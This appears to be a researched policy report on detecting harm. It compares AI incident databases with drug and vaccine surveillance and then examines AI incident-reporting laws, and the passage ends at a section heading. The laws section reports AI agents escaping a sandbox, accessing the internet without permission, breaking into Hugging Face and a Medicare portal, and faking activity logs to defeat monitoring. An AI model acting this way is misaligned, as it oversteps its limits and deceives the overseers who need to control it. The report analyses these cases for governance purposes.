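Even when a company discloses a risk, readers learn little about what happened. The researchers counted a risk as disclosed if a filing mentioned the right type of harm, and for one incident the matching passage was Microsoft's remark that "AI algorithms may be flawed." Companies began disclosing a new type of risk 972 times. Only 6% of these disclosures came within a year after the company had an incident of that type, and nearly all came in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT, which suggests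 that companies were responding to general concern about AI. The filings also leave out private companies such as OpenAI, which had more incidents in the databases than any company in the comparison except Alphabet, Google's parent.

### What a list of incidents can support

A list of incidents shows what kinds of harm have occurred and can help explain how they happened. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* includes a case from Almendralejo in Spain, where pupils used an app to turn ordinary photographs of their classmates into nude images. The girls in the pictures had never used the app, so parental controls on their devices would not have protected them. At a school near Baltimore, an AI weapons detector mistook a bag of crisps for a gun, and armed police handcuffed a student. Nobody had to confirm the alert before the police responded. One case like these is enough to reveal a weakness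 worth fixing, even if many others go unrecorded.

The same study's ranking of harms is much less informative. Of its 1,331 incidents involving children, 1,143 came from the OECD's news monitor. Sexualised depiction was the most common specific harm to individual children, with 316 incidents, while addiction or compulsive use accounted for 79. According to the study, this ranking reflects which harms become public, and emotional dependency seldom does.

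A list can also provide a lower bound on the number of harms, but only after somebody has checked the entries. When Mengesha and colleagues used a language model to count the harms in the AIID's 12 matching entries for 2025, the total was between 10,014 and 110,025. Almost all of these came from two general reports, neither of which documented thousands of separate victims. One of the reports was about OpenAI's statement on how many users showed signs of suicidal thinking.

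A rising count is evidence of a trend in harm only if the share of harms that reach the database stays roughly constant. The AIID added 108 incidents between November 2025 and January 2026 and 148 between May and July, an increase of 37%. More harm could explain the increase, but so could more contributors, faster editors or greater press interest. Readers can easily mistake a rise in recorded incidents for a rise in harm. Abraham and colleagues recount that Atherton's blog post *AI Incident Roundup* (2026), which covered the winter months, described deepfake-enabled fraud as "now a default business model". Four days later, a *Guardian* headline read "Deepfake fraud taking place on an industrial scale, study finds".

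## How did medicine learn of rare and slow harms, and how late?

Drug regulators have worked with incomplete records of harm for much longer than AI regulators. After an untested medicine killed more than 100 people, American law began in 1938 to require evidence that a drug was safe before it went on sale, and it still does. Amendments in 1962 made companies report adverse reactions, as Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recount in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. Trials can therefore stop a dangerous drug before the public takes it, but after approval regulators depend mainly on evidence from patients who have already been harmed.

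Drug trials are usually too small to reveal rare reactions. If 3,000 people take a drug and none of them has a particular reaction, then by the rule of three it could still affect one person in 1,000. Trials also tend to be short, and they often exclude people who are frail or take several other medicines. They can miss a reaction that takes years to appear, or a small increase in an illness that many patients would have had anyway.

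### RotaShield and the first 15 reports

In August 1998, American regulators licensed RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea and was then killing about 600,000 young children a year worldwide. There had already been a weak sign of harm in the trials. According to *Intussusception Among Recipients of Rotavirus Vaccine*, a 1999 report by the CDC, the US public health agency, five of 10,054 vaccinated infants developed intussusception, against one of 4,633 infants in the comparison groups. In this condition, one part of the bowel folds into another and blocks it. If the vaccine were harmless, chance would produce a difference at least that large about 39% of the time, so the trials could not show that RotaShield caused the cases. The manufacturer listed intussusception on the label as a possible reaction, and the CDC's advisers asked for monitoring.

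Doctors, manufacturers and families can report suspected reactions to the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS). In the previous eight years, it had received four reports of intussusception after other vaccines. By early July 1999, it had received 15 after RotaShield.

That number alone did not show a danger, because infants sometimes develop intussusception without any vaccine, at a rate of about 51 per 100,000 a year. Doctors had given roughly 1.5 million doses by June. In the week after each dose, chance alone would produce

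1,500,000 × (7/365) × (51/100,000) ≈ 15 cases.

VAERS had only 11 comparable cases. But doctors do not report every case, and the timing was suspicious. Twelve of the 15 infants fell ill within a week of a dose, and 13 fell ill after the first of the three doses. At the health-care provider Kaiser Permanente in northern California, the rate in the week after vaccination was 5.7 times the rate in unvaccinated infants, though the 95% interval ran from 0.7 to 50. Early data from Minnesota showed a similar rate after vaccination.

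On July 16, the CDC recommended postponing the vaccine, although none of this evidence was conclusive. A short delay would do little harm, because the rotavirus season was still four to six months away in most of the country and more data were due within several months.

Those data confirmed the suspicion. Infants were 37 times as likely to develop intussusception three to seven days after their first dose as unvaccinated infants, according to CDC's *Suspension of Rotavirus Vaccine After Reports of Intussusception* (2004). The added risk was one case per 5,000 to 11,000 vaccinated infants, so the original trials would have had only one or two extra cases. The manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October 1999.

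By the end of that year, VAERS had 112 reports of cases that began before mid-August. Some of those infants fell ill after the July count, but much of the increase probably came from doctors reporting older cases after they heard about the problem.

The first of the reported illnesses occurred in November 1998, and the suspension came about eight months later. This was fast partly because the illness was distinctive and appeared within days of a dose whose date parents and doctors knew. The harm was also common enough to find. The CDC contrasts it with paralysis from the oral polio vaccine, which occurred once in 750,000 to 1.2 million doses.

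### A trial designed around one rare harm

Merck was already developing another rotavirus vaccine, RotaTeq, when problems with RotaShield emerged. *Evaluating the safety of a rotavirus vaccine* (Heyse, Kuter and colleagues, 2008) describes the trial that followed, which enrolled about 70,000 infants at more than 500 sites. Half received a placebo. Staff contacted the parents 7, 14 and 42 days after each dose, and completed the safety follow-up for more than 99.9% of the infants. The planners expected only about eight cases of intussusception among the first 60,000 infants if the vaccine did not raise the risk.

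A safety board compared the two groups throughout the trial. If the vaccine added no risk, each new case was equally likely to come from either group, so the chance that the first six would all occur in vaccinated infants was (1/2)⁶, or 1.6%. Because that was below the 2.5% limit, the board could have recommended stopping the trial after such a result. Five cases to none would not have been enough, because the chance of that is 3.1%.

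In simulations, a harmless vaccine had a 6% chance of triggering a stop, while one as dangerous as RotaShield had an 85% to 91% chance, depending on the estimate of RotaShield's risk.

The risk was similar in the two groups, but with so few cases, that result could rule out only a large increase. If eight cases had split evenly between the groups, the vaccine could still have multiplied the risk by about five.

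### Vioxx and the dispute over the trials

Merck's painkiller Vioxx (rofecoxib), which went on sale in 1999, relieved arthritis with less damage to the stomach than older drugs. It also raised the risk of heart attacks. These were already common among older people, so when an older patient on Vioxx had a heart attack, the doctor had little reason to suspect the drug.

The first strong signal came from a trial called VIGOR, which compared Vioxx with another painkiller, naproxen, in 8,076 patients. *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?* reports that about 0.5% of those taking Vioxx had heart attacks, compared with 0.1% of those taking naproxen. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) received the results in June 2000, about a year after approving the drug.

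VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Vioxx caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The researchers who ran the trial favoured the second explanation, according to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*. It was biologically plausible because naproxen affects blood clotting somewhat as aspirin does. But naproxen would have had to prevent four in five heart attacks to account for the whole difference between the groups. Aspirin prevented fewer than half in its best-known trial in healthy men.

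Placebo-controlled trials could separate the two explanations, but each contained few heart attacks. Researchers later pooled 30 of these trials to see what Merck could have learned and when. By December 2000, patients taking Vioxx had died or had a cardiovascular event such as a heart attack about 2.2 times as often as those taking a placebo, with a 95% interval from 0.93 to 5.81. By June 2001, the estimate had fallen to 1.35 and the lower limit had reached 1.00. By September 2004, the estimate was 1.43 and the interval ran from 1.16 to 1.76.

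Merck called the pooled analysis flawed, and all its authors had worked as consultants for people suing the company, MDedge reported. Testing the data again after each new trial also raises the chance of a false alarm, and the June 2001 result was so close to the threshold for statistical significance that it probably would not have been significant after a correction for this. *Cardiovascular safety of rofecoxib (Vioxx)* concludes that definitive evidence from large enough randomised trials was lacking before 2004. Still, the 2001 results were a good reason to run a trial designed to measure the risk to the heart.

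Researchers who later reviewed the Vioxx case found that Merck did not promptly give the FDA all of its evidence. In April 2001, Merck's internal analysis of two trials counted 34 deaths among 1,069 patients assigned to Vioxx and 12 among 1,078 assigned to a placebo, a death rate 2.9 times as high. The company's July report to the FDA used a method that focuses on deaths during treatment. For the same trials, it counted 29 deaths with Vioxx and 17 with the placebo, which lowered the ratio to 1.7.

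The FDA added a warning to the label of Vioxx in April 2002. Merck withdrew the drug in September 2004, after a trial testing whether it could prevent bowel growths showed that patients taking it had more heart attacks and strokes after 18 months of treatment than patients taking a placebo. By then, more than 80 million people had taken Vioxx.

In *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data*, Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues (2026) multiply those 80 million patients by the trial's 16 extra heart attacks and strokes per 1,000 and get a possible 1.3 million extra events worldwide. This estimate is probably much too high, because patients in the trial took the drug for up to three years and many ordinary patients took it only briefly.

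They also tested whether British medical records could have revealed the danger sooner. One method compared 3,218 Vioxx users who had a first heart attack, stroke or heart failure with 10,745 similar users who had not. It showed a significant increase in risk after the drug had been on sale for three years. The other compared each patient's Vioxx use just before the event with their use in earlier months, and showed an increase after two years of sales, in 2001.

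The second method may have exaggerated the risk. A new drug's sales tend to grow, so patients are more likely to be taking it in recent months even if it does them no harm. Over the whole period, the added risk was 83% by this method and 18% by the other. The researchers also knew which drug and illness to examine, whereas a regulator in 2001 would have had to pick that pair out of thousands.

### Asbestos and diseases that take decades

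With asbestos, even perfect records would have shown little for many years. The mineral scars the lungs, a disease called asbestosis. It also causes lung cancer and mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the chest or abdomen that typically appears 30 to 40 years after first exposure. These are the main dates in Britain:

| Year | What people learned | What the authorities did |
|---|---|---|
| 1898 | A factory inspector, Lucy Deane, describes the harm that asbestos dust does to workers | No specific rules |
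| 1906 | A doctor, Montague Murray, tells a government committee about a dead asbestos worker who had been the last survivor of ten from the same room | The committee does not add the disease to the list for compensation |
| 1930 | Merewether and Price find scarred lungs in about a quarter of 363 workers | Dust controls in asbestos factories, 1931 |
| 1955 | Richard Doll finds 11 deaths from lung cancer in a group of long-term workers, where about one would be expected | No immediate change |
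| 1960 | Wagner and colleagues report 33 mesothelioma patients in South Africa, nearly all with probable exposure | Wider dust controls, 1969 |
| 1985–1999 | The cancers are well established | Bans on blue and brown asbestos in 1985 and white asbestos in 1999 |

In a widely used model, a person's yearly risk of mesothelioma grows with roughly the third power of the time since first exposure, so the total number of cases grows with the fourth power. If we follow a group of workers for 50 years and ignore deaths from other causes, the share of their cases that appears in the first ten years is

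(10/50)⁴ = 0.16%.

After 20 years it is only 2.6%. If 100 of 1,000 new workers developed the disease within 50 years, a study of their first decade would probably find no cases.

Mesothelioma was nevertheless easier to trace to asbestos than lung cancer was. It is very rare without asbestos exposure, which makes it a signature harm like the cancer that DES caused. Smoking causes far more lung cancer than asbestos does, so Doll had to compare asbestos workers with national death rates to show that they died of it more often than expected.

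Latency does not explain all the delay. Asbestosis appeared sooner than the cancers, and by 1930 the British government had good evidence of it. But the 1931 rules covered dust in only parts of the asbestos industry and left out many people who handled asbestos elsewhere, such as shipyard workers. White asbestos remained legal in Britain for almost 40 years after the mesothelioma study. In the United States, the Environmental Protection Agency banned most asbestos products in 1989, but a court overturned most of the ban two years later because the agency had not shown that milder measures would be inadequate.

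People also kept getting ill after exposure to asbestos had declined. Mesothelioma killed about 2,500 people a year in Britain during the 2010s, mostly because of exposure at work decades earlier. Regulators who wait for deaths before acting on such a slow disease cannot prevent the further deaths that past exposure has already made likely.

### What regulators can learn from voluntary reports

Most drug-safety systems still rely on *spontaneous reports*, which doctors, patients and companies send in when they suspect a reaction. *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that had searched for reactions more intensively, to estimate how many go unreported. The median share that went unreported was 94%, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%. For specific serious reactions to specific drugs, the median was still 85%.

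Severity alone does not ensure a report. Toxic epidermal necrolysis makes large areas of skin peel away and is often fatal, yet Canadian doctors reported only 4% of 674 cases over six years, according to *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings*. By contrast, the CDC estimates that VAERS received about half of the intussusception cases that followed RotaShield. The vaccine's label had warned doctors of the risk, and they had been specifically asked to report cases.

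Analysts can still find patterns in such incomplete data by *disproportionality analysis*. This method checks whether one reaction makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. Suppose a regulator has these reports:

| | Bowel obstruction | Other reactions | All reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| New drug | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |
| All other drugs | 2,000 | 998,000 | 1,000,000 |

Bowel obstruction accounts for 2% of the reports about the new drug and 0.2% of the reports about the others. Dividing the first share by the second gives the *proportional reporting ratio* (PRR):

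PRR = (20 / 1,000) / (2,000 / 1,000,000) = 10.

A common rule flags a drug for review if the ratio is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and the chi-squared value is at least 4. Chance alone produces a chi-squared value that high in about one comparison in 20, so a regulator who screens thousands of combinations will get many false alarms.

Calculating the ratio does not require knowing how many people took the drug. Under-reporting does not necessarily distort it either. If doctors reported only 6% of every reaction to every drug, all the numbers in the table would shrink by the same proportion and the ratio would stay at 10. But reporting rates vary with the reaction and with publicity. If a news story led to another 1,000 reports of nausea from the new drug, the ratio for bowel obstruction would fall to 5, even though the number of obstructions had not changed.

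This method works poorly for harms like those of Vioxx. If heart attacks made up 2.5% of reports about other drugs and 3% of those about a new painkiller, the PRR would be only 1.2. Doctors also tend not to report a heart attack as a drug reaction, since so many patients have one for other reasons.

### Active surveillance

In *active surveillance*, researchers look for harm in existing medical records instead of waiting for reports. The FDA's Sentinel system, for example, analyses records held by health insurers and hospitals. To measure a risk this way, researchers need to know who received the product and when, what happened to them afterwards, and how often the same outcomes occur without the product.

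Mini-Sentinel, the pilot version, had all of this for RotaTeq. *Intussusception risk after rotavirus vaccination in U.S. infants* (2014) used data from three health plans covering 507,874 first doses. The researchers found possible cases through billing codes and checked them against medical records. They mainly compared the days soon after a dose with later days in the same children, which removes lasting differences between families who vaccinate and families who do not. They found about 1.5 extra cases per 100,000 first doses (95% interval 0.2 to 3.2).

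That is roughly a seventh of RotaShield's risk. It would have produced about half an extra case among the 35,000 or so infants who received RotaTeq in Merck's trial. The vaccine stayed in use because it prevented far more serious illness than it caused.

Surveillance can also run continuously, but each look at the data is another opportunity for a false alarm. With five evenly spaced looks, each using the usual 5% standard, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 14%. *Sequential tests* use a stricter threshold to keep the total at 5%. One version, developed for vaccine monitoring, compares the number of cases so far, c, with the number expected if the vaccine adds no risk, μ. Whenever c is larger than μ, analysts calculate

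LLR = c × ln(c/μ) − (c − μ).

This *log-likelihood ratio* measures how much better the data fit a raised risk than no added risk. The analysts raise an alarm if the ratio passes a threshold they set in advance, usually between 3 and 4.

*Risk of intussusception after monovalent rotavirus vaccination* used data from the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a CDC network that links vaccination records to medical records. Six infants had intussusception within a week of receiving Rotarix, a third rotavirus vaccine, when 0.72 cases were expected. That gives an LLR of 7.4, well above the threshold. For RotaTeq, there were eight cases when 7.11 were expected, which gives an LLR of only 0.05. The study therefore found no significant risk from RotaTeq, while Mini-Sentinel did. With so few cases, chance could easily explain the disagreement.

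### What adverse-event reports show about AI medical devices

AI medical devices are a useful test because their makers already have to report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA. Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*, linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 devices. Two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood-sugar monitor, accounted for 594 of them, or 63%. (The researchers also state that fewer than five devices account for over 98% of the reports, but in their own breakdown the four largest product categories account for 82%.)

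A device with many reports is not necessarily especially dangerous, because its manufacturer may be unusually careful about reporting, and the database does not record how often anybody uses the device. The event date was missing from 32% of the reports, and the location was missing from all of them. Two reports involving a blood-sugar monitor were classified as deaths, but the monitor had nothing to do with either death. A system for monitoring patients remotely had only two reports, but both described a failure to send emergency alerts to the right people.

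Some AI errors also can't be seen in a single case. If a device gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease and the patient is healthy, the estimate may still have been correct. But if it gives 80% to each of 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, the device is clearly miscalibrated, even though no single result is obviously a malfunction. Babic and colleagues point out that a reporting system built around individual events doesn't capture this kind of error. They suggest that manufacturers report quarterly on changes to a device's training data and the conditions in which people use it.

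Recalls provide another check on the reports. Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found that 43 had been recalled. For 22 of the 43, they found no matching report in the FDA's database and no safety notice from the 18 European countries they searched. A manufacturer can find a fault through its own checks before it hurts anyone, and the researchers may have missed reports that gave a device's name differently, so the missing reports don't prove that companies hid injuries. But in about half of the recalls, an outsider relying on the public record of harm would have had no warning.

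In *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), Reuters found eight reports about the TruDi surgical navigation system from before its maker added AI, and at least 100 from afterwards. The system's current owner says the reports show only that surgeons were using TruDi when something went wrong, and that there is no credible evidence that it caused any injury. The increase deserves investigation, starting with how many operations used TruDi before and after the change.

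### Where the comparison with drugs breaks down

Gailmard and colleagues propose a national reporting system for AI that would start with a narrow set of severe events. Developers would have to report these events, and everyone else could do so voluntarily. The reports could reveal new kinds of failure, as VAERS did. To measure how much harm a system causes, regulators would also need the elements of active surveillance, and AI products differ greatly in which of these they have.

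| What surveillance needs | Vaccine | AI device in a hospital | General-purpose chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| A known exposed population | Vaccination records | Patient records, if the hospital logs the device's output | Account records, which the company holds |
| Linked outcomes | Later diagnoses and hospital stays | The same patients' later diagnoses | Very little beyond the conversation itself |
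| A comparison group | The same children at other times, or unvaccinated children | Similar patients before the hospital adopted the device | Users who have not yet received an update |

Hospitals are well placed to do active surveillance. The study that found Epic's model missed two-thirds of sepsis cases is an example, since the researchers had the model's scores and the patients' outcomes for the same hospital stays. Chatbot companies can count their users but seldom know what happens to them later. Disproportionality analysis would not need usage figures, but it only shows whether one product's reports differ from the rest. If all chatbots flattered distressed users to a similar degree, none would stand out.

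A dose of AI is also harder to define than a dose of vaccine, for which a record gives the product, the amount and the date. Two people who each spend an hour with the same chatbot may have very different exposures if one is fixing a spreadsheet and the other is talking about suicide. Researchers could count hours, messages or conversations on a particular subject, and each choice might give a different rate of harm. Someone hurt by another person's use of AI, such as the target of a deepfake, has no usage record.

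Drugs also stay nearly the same after they go on sale, so evidence about Vioxx from 2000 still applied to the tablets that patients took in 2004. AI companies often replace a model within months. In the final Vioxx trial, the added risk became apparent only after 18 months of treatment. A chatbot that harmed its users as slowly would probably have gone through several versions by then, and researchers might not be able to tell which one caused the harm. If companies recorded which version each person used, when, and for how long, researchers could at least estimate the effect of each user's total exposure.

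## What do AI incident-reporting laws catch?

AI developers are starting to face reporting duties like those of drug companies, but most of the new laws require a report only after serious harm. In the United States, no federal law covers AI incidents in general. Existing rules apply in particular situations, such as a leak of personal data or a hack that matters to a listed company's investors (Merken and Scarcella, 2026, *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?*). A developer that discovers alarming behaviour during a test may have no clear duty to disclose it. The more specific rules come from the European Union, a few American states and the US federal road-safety regulator.

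### The rules in December 2026

The EU's AI Act contains two reporting duties. Article 55 covers developers of the most powerful general-purpose models and has applied since August 2025. The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. A voluntary Code of Practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, adds specific deadlines. Article 73 covers AI systems for high-risk uses, such as hiring. EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk rules in 2026, so Article 73 will have little effect until 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

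California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027. Both apply to *frontier models*, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports from makers and operators of automated vehicles since 2021.

| Regime | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who sees it | Near misses? | Internal testing? |
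|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 and the code | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | Death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; breach of fundamental-rights law; irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | No | Disputed |
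| EU, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | The same harms, without the code's addition; for medical devices, only breaches of fundamental-rights law | 15 days; 10 for a death, 2 for infrastructure | National regulators | No | No |
| California, SB 53 | Frontier developers | Death or injury from loss of control or stolen models; catastrophic harm; dangerous deception of the developer | 15 days; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk to life | Office of Emergency Services | Only deception | Yes |
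| New York, RAISE Act (from January) | Frontier developers | Essentially the same | 72 hours | A new state technology office | Only deception | Yes |
| NHTSA crash order | Makers and operators of automated vehicles | A crash during or just after use of the system | 5 days if serious; monthly for lesser driverless crashes | NHTSA, which publishes much of the data | No | Yes, on public roads |
| Federal demands of October 2026 | AI developers | Any incident involving their models | "Immediately" | A White House task force | Only in voluntary guidance | Yes |

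After Anthropic disclosed that its models had submitted visa applications to the US government, President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force told developers to disclose incidents immediately and fix any harm. Its leaders warned that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). However, they discussed no new laws or rules at their first formal meeting, and they still had to build a system for receiving reports.

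The next day, three federal agencies published voluntary guidance that goes further than any of the laws. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes its main category, the "control incident". In a control incident, an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and so compromises its operator's controls. An incident counts even if it affects nobody outside the company. The guidance also defines a control near miss, which creates a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

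### Harm comes first, then the deadline

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two require death or injury, either because someone stole or tampered with a model's weights or because the developer lost control of a model. A third is catastrophic harm, meaning more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in an incident where a model helped create a weapon of mass destruction, committed something like a serious crime without human oversight, or evaded control. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring in a way that shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe.

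California's lawmakers narrowed these triggers before passing the bill. San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* reported that they removed the duty to report hacking that caused no physical harm, while New York's bill at the time required reports even of potential harm. New York then amended its law to align it with California's, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). New York kept a shorter reporting deadline but dropped its broader trigger, which would have required reports of some failures before they hurt anyone.

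Deadlines in most of these laws start when the company learns of the incident. The regulator's total wait is therefore

detection lag + time allowed for reporting.

A shorter reporting deadline reduces only the delay between detection and report. Anthropic detected its model's false murder tip in late September and told the police on October 7. A law requiring it to report within 72 hours of detection would have cut the total delay of 81 days by four to 13 days.

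A deadline would have made more difference in Australia. According to *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026), OpenAI waited a month after discovering that its agent had breached the Medicare portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. A 72-hour limit would have eliminated most of that delay.

It can also be unclear when a company has learned of an incident. At OpenAI, one team noticed the agents' forbidden internet access weeks before the leaders responsible for incident response understood the problem. California gives companies 15 days to report after "discovering" an incident, but the law does not specify whose discovery counts. If the 15 days start only when senior managers find out, poor internal communication can delay a report indefinitely.

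These rules also give companies a reason not to search their logs closely, because they might find incidents they would have to report. SB 53 partly counters this by requiring large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical incidents. The state can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow this plan, but they write it themselves and can make it weak enough to follow easily. They must also regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models, whether or not anything has gone wrong.

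### Did anyone have to report the Hugging Face break-in?

The first prominent test of these laws came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents escaped its control and broke into another company. At a hearing on August 10, an official from California's Office of Emergency Services said the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. Nobody had died or been injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion.

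California's AI law excludes safety evaluations only from its trigger for deception, and only if they are "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI. The exclusion therefore doesn't cover those tests, although KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives it as another reason the incident slipped past the law.

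The deception trigger arguably applied, because Mission Local reports that the agents faked parts of their activity logs, which looks like an attempt to defeat monitoring. It is less clear whether this showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk", a phrase the law leaves open to interpretation. California's attorney general is investigating the hack.

State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the break-in. That bill, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required a report when a model acted without a user's request, if this increased the risk of critical harm. Its wording fits the break-in better than SB 53's does, although OpenAI could still have disputed whether the risk had increased.

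In Europe, OpenAI did notify the authorities. But lawyers disagree about whether it had to, for two separate reasons.

Fischer and Presta argue that the intrusion may not be severe enough to fall under the EU AI Act's list of harms, because it killed or injured nobody and may not count as serious harm to property. The Commission's guidance includes cybersecurity breaches, but it is not binding. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes instead that the intrusion was reportable, but warns that future incidents may not be. The uncertainty has already affected another case. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité* reports that OpenAI filed no formal report on an incident involving RubyGems, a library of software packages, although the AI Office knew about it and was in contact with the company.

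The other reason is that the Act excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. *欧盟首次对通用人工智能模型发出信息请求函，聚焦系统性风险* (2026), a legal commentary published by 虎嗅网, argues that developers' duties, including incident reporting, therefore begin only when a model goes on sale. KQED reports that the break-in involved GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased OpenAI model. The exemption is easier to claim for the unreleased model. OpenAI has also signed the Code of Practice, whose reporting commitment covers a model's whole life, but the code is voluntary and cannot extend the law.

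The Commission has not settled either question. In October it asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their agents' break-ins, after finding their earlier disclosures insufficient. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that formal investigations could open that month or in January. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) quotes a Commission spokesperson as saying that it had only sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks during internal research, which would give the Commission a case that did not rely on the reporting duty. Fines can reach 3% of a company's annual sales.

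Even a clear duty to report would have changed little here. The code gives a company five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach after it learns that a model was involved. OpenAI made the connection to Hugging Face on July 20, so its report would have been due on July 25, four days after it told the public. A rule based on control incidents could have required a report in late May, when an OpenAI team noticed agents using the internet without permission. With a 72-hour deadline, the government would have learned of this about six weeks before the break-in.

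### Three failures that might never produce a report

Now suppose three imaginary failures occur after all of the rules in the table have taken effect.

A chatbot built on a frontier model very rarely recommends a fatal dose of a common medicine. In March 2029, a user follows the advice and dies. The family finds the conversation and writes to the company on April 20.

In the same month, an AI coding tool leaves a security hole in software that controls a power grid. An attacker uses the hole to cause a blackout in March 2032, and several hospital patients die as a result. Investigators trace the flaw to the tool that September.

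A third product, used by millions, raises the share of users who need hospital treatment for depression from 1% to 1.1%. Nobody can tell which patients needed treatment because of it.

| Regime | Rare: the fatal dose | Latent: the power grid | Hard to trace: depression |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 55 and the code | By April 30, 2029 | September 2032, within days of the company learning of its model's role | No report from individual cases; perhaps one after a large study |
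| EU, Article 73 | Probably none; if the chatbot counts as a medical device, medical-device law covers the death instead | Probably none, because the coding tool is not itself a high-risk system | None unless the product has a high-risk use outside medicine and someone shows a likely link |
| California and New York | None | None | None |
| NHTSA crash order | None | None | None |
| Federal demands of October 2026 | Unclear | Unclear | Probably none |

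The EU's rules are best at catching the fatal dose case, because they require a report after a single death with a likely link to the model. California and New York would probably not require a report, since the chatbot gave bad advice but no one lost control of it.

In the power grid case, even the European report arrives three and a half years after the tool made the mistake. If a researcher had found the security hole in 2030, no AI law in the table would have required a report, because nobody would have been harmed yet. A separate EU law, the Cyber Resilience Act, would require the software's maker to report the hole once attackers were exploiting it, but that report need not mention AI. California's law would not apply even if the blackout killed 100 people. It counts harm as catastrophic only if the model does one of a few specific things, such as carrying out a cyberattack itself,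 and writing faulty code is not one of them.

Incident-reporting laws could miss the harm from the product that causes depression for a different reason. The chance that the product caused any one patient's depression is about 9%, which a company could reasonably treat as too low to report. Even if a large study established that thousands of patients had been harmed, the company could argue that a statistical pattern is not an incident. Shortening the deadline from 15 days to 72 hours would make no difference, because there would be no incident date to count from.

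The voluntary federal guidance doesn't fill these gaps either. In all three cases the model does its assigned job badly without crossing any limit its operator has set.

### What the crash order has achieved

NHTSA's crash order is the best evidence of what a reporting mandate can do. A company must report a qualifying crash if the automated system was in use at any time in the 30 seconds before it, even if nobody has shown that the system caused the crash. This avoids much of the problem of attribution, because investigators look for the cause after the company has reported the crash.

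The order also catches minor events that journalists would ignore. From July 2021 to May 2022, companies reported 130 crashes involving driverless systems, 108 of them with no reported injuries. Such reports can lead to repairs before anyone gets hurt. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating 22 incidents involving Waymo's cars, some of which it had learned about through the order. They included collisions with gates and chains, and none had caused a reported injury. A year later, Waymo recalled the software on 1,212 vehicles to deal with such collisions.

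But a mandate cannot make companies report what they don't know about. Over the same ten months, carmakers reported 392 crashes involving driver-assistance systems, in which a human remains responsible for driving. Tesla accounted for 273 of them, or 70%. Tesla had many such cars on the road, and its cars send crash data to the company automatically, while other manufacturers may hear of a crash only if a customer complains. NHTSA warns against using the totals to compare manufacturers. The order does not require companies to report the miles their cars have driven, so the totals cannot give a crash rate.

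Some reports have also been late. In August 2025, NHTSA opened an audit of Tesla after finding numerous reports of crashes that had happened several months or more earlier. Most of these reports had been due within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla blamed a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

After one of Cruise's robotaxis struck and dragged a pedestrian in October 2023, the company's first reports to NHTSA were quick but left out the dragging. Cruise agreed in 2024 to pay a $1.5 million penalty, and later a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. Regulators could discover the omission because there was video of the crash, but an AI company may have complete control over the records of its tests.

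NHTSA relaxed the order in June 2025 in response to experience. It extended the deadline for reporting serious crashes from one day to five and stopped requiring reports of minor driverless crashes with $1,000 or less in property damage. The broad initial rule had given the agency the data it needed to decide what to leave out. A rule that started with only deaths and catastrophes would provide much less information about which smaller events deserve attention.

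### Widening the trigger

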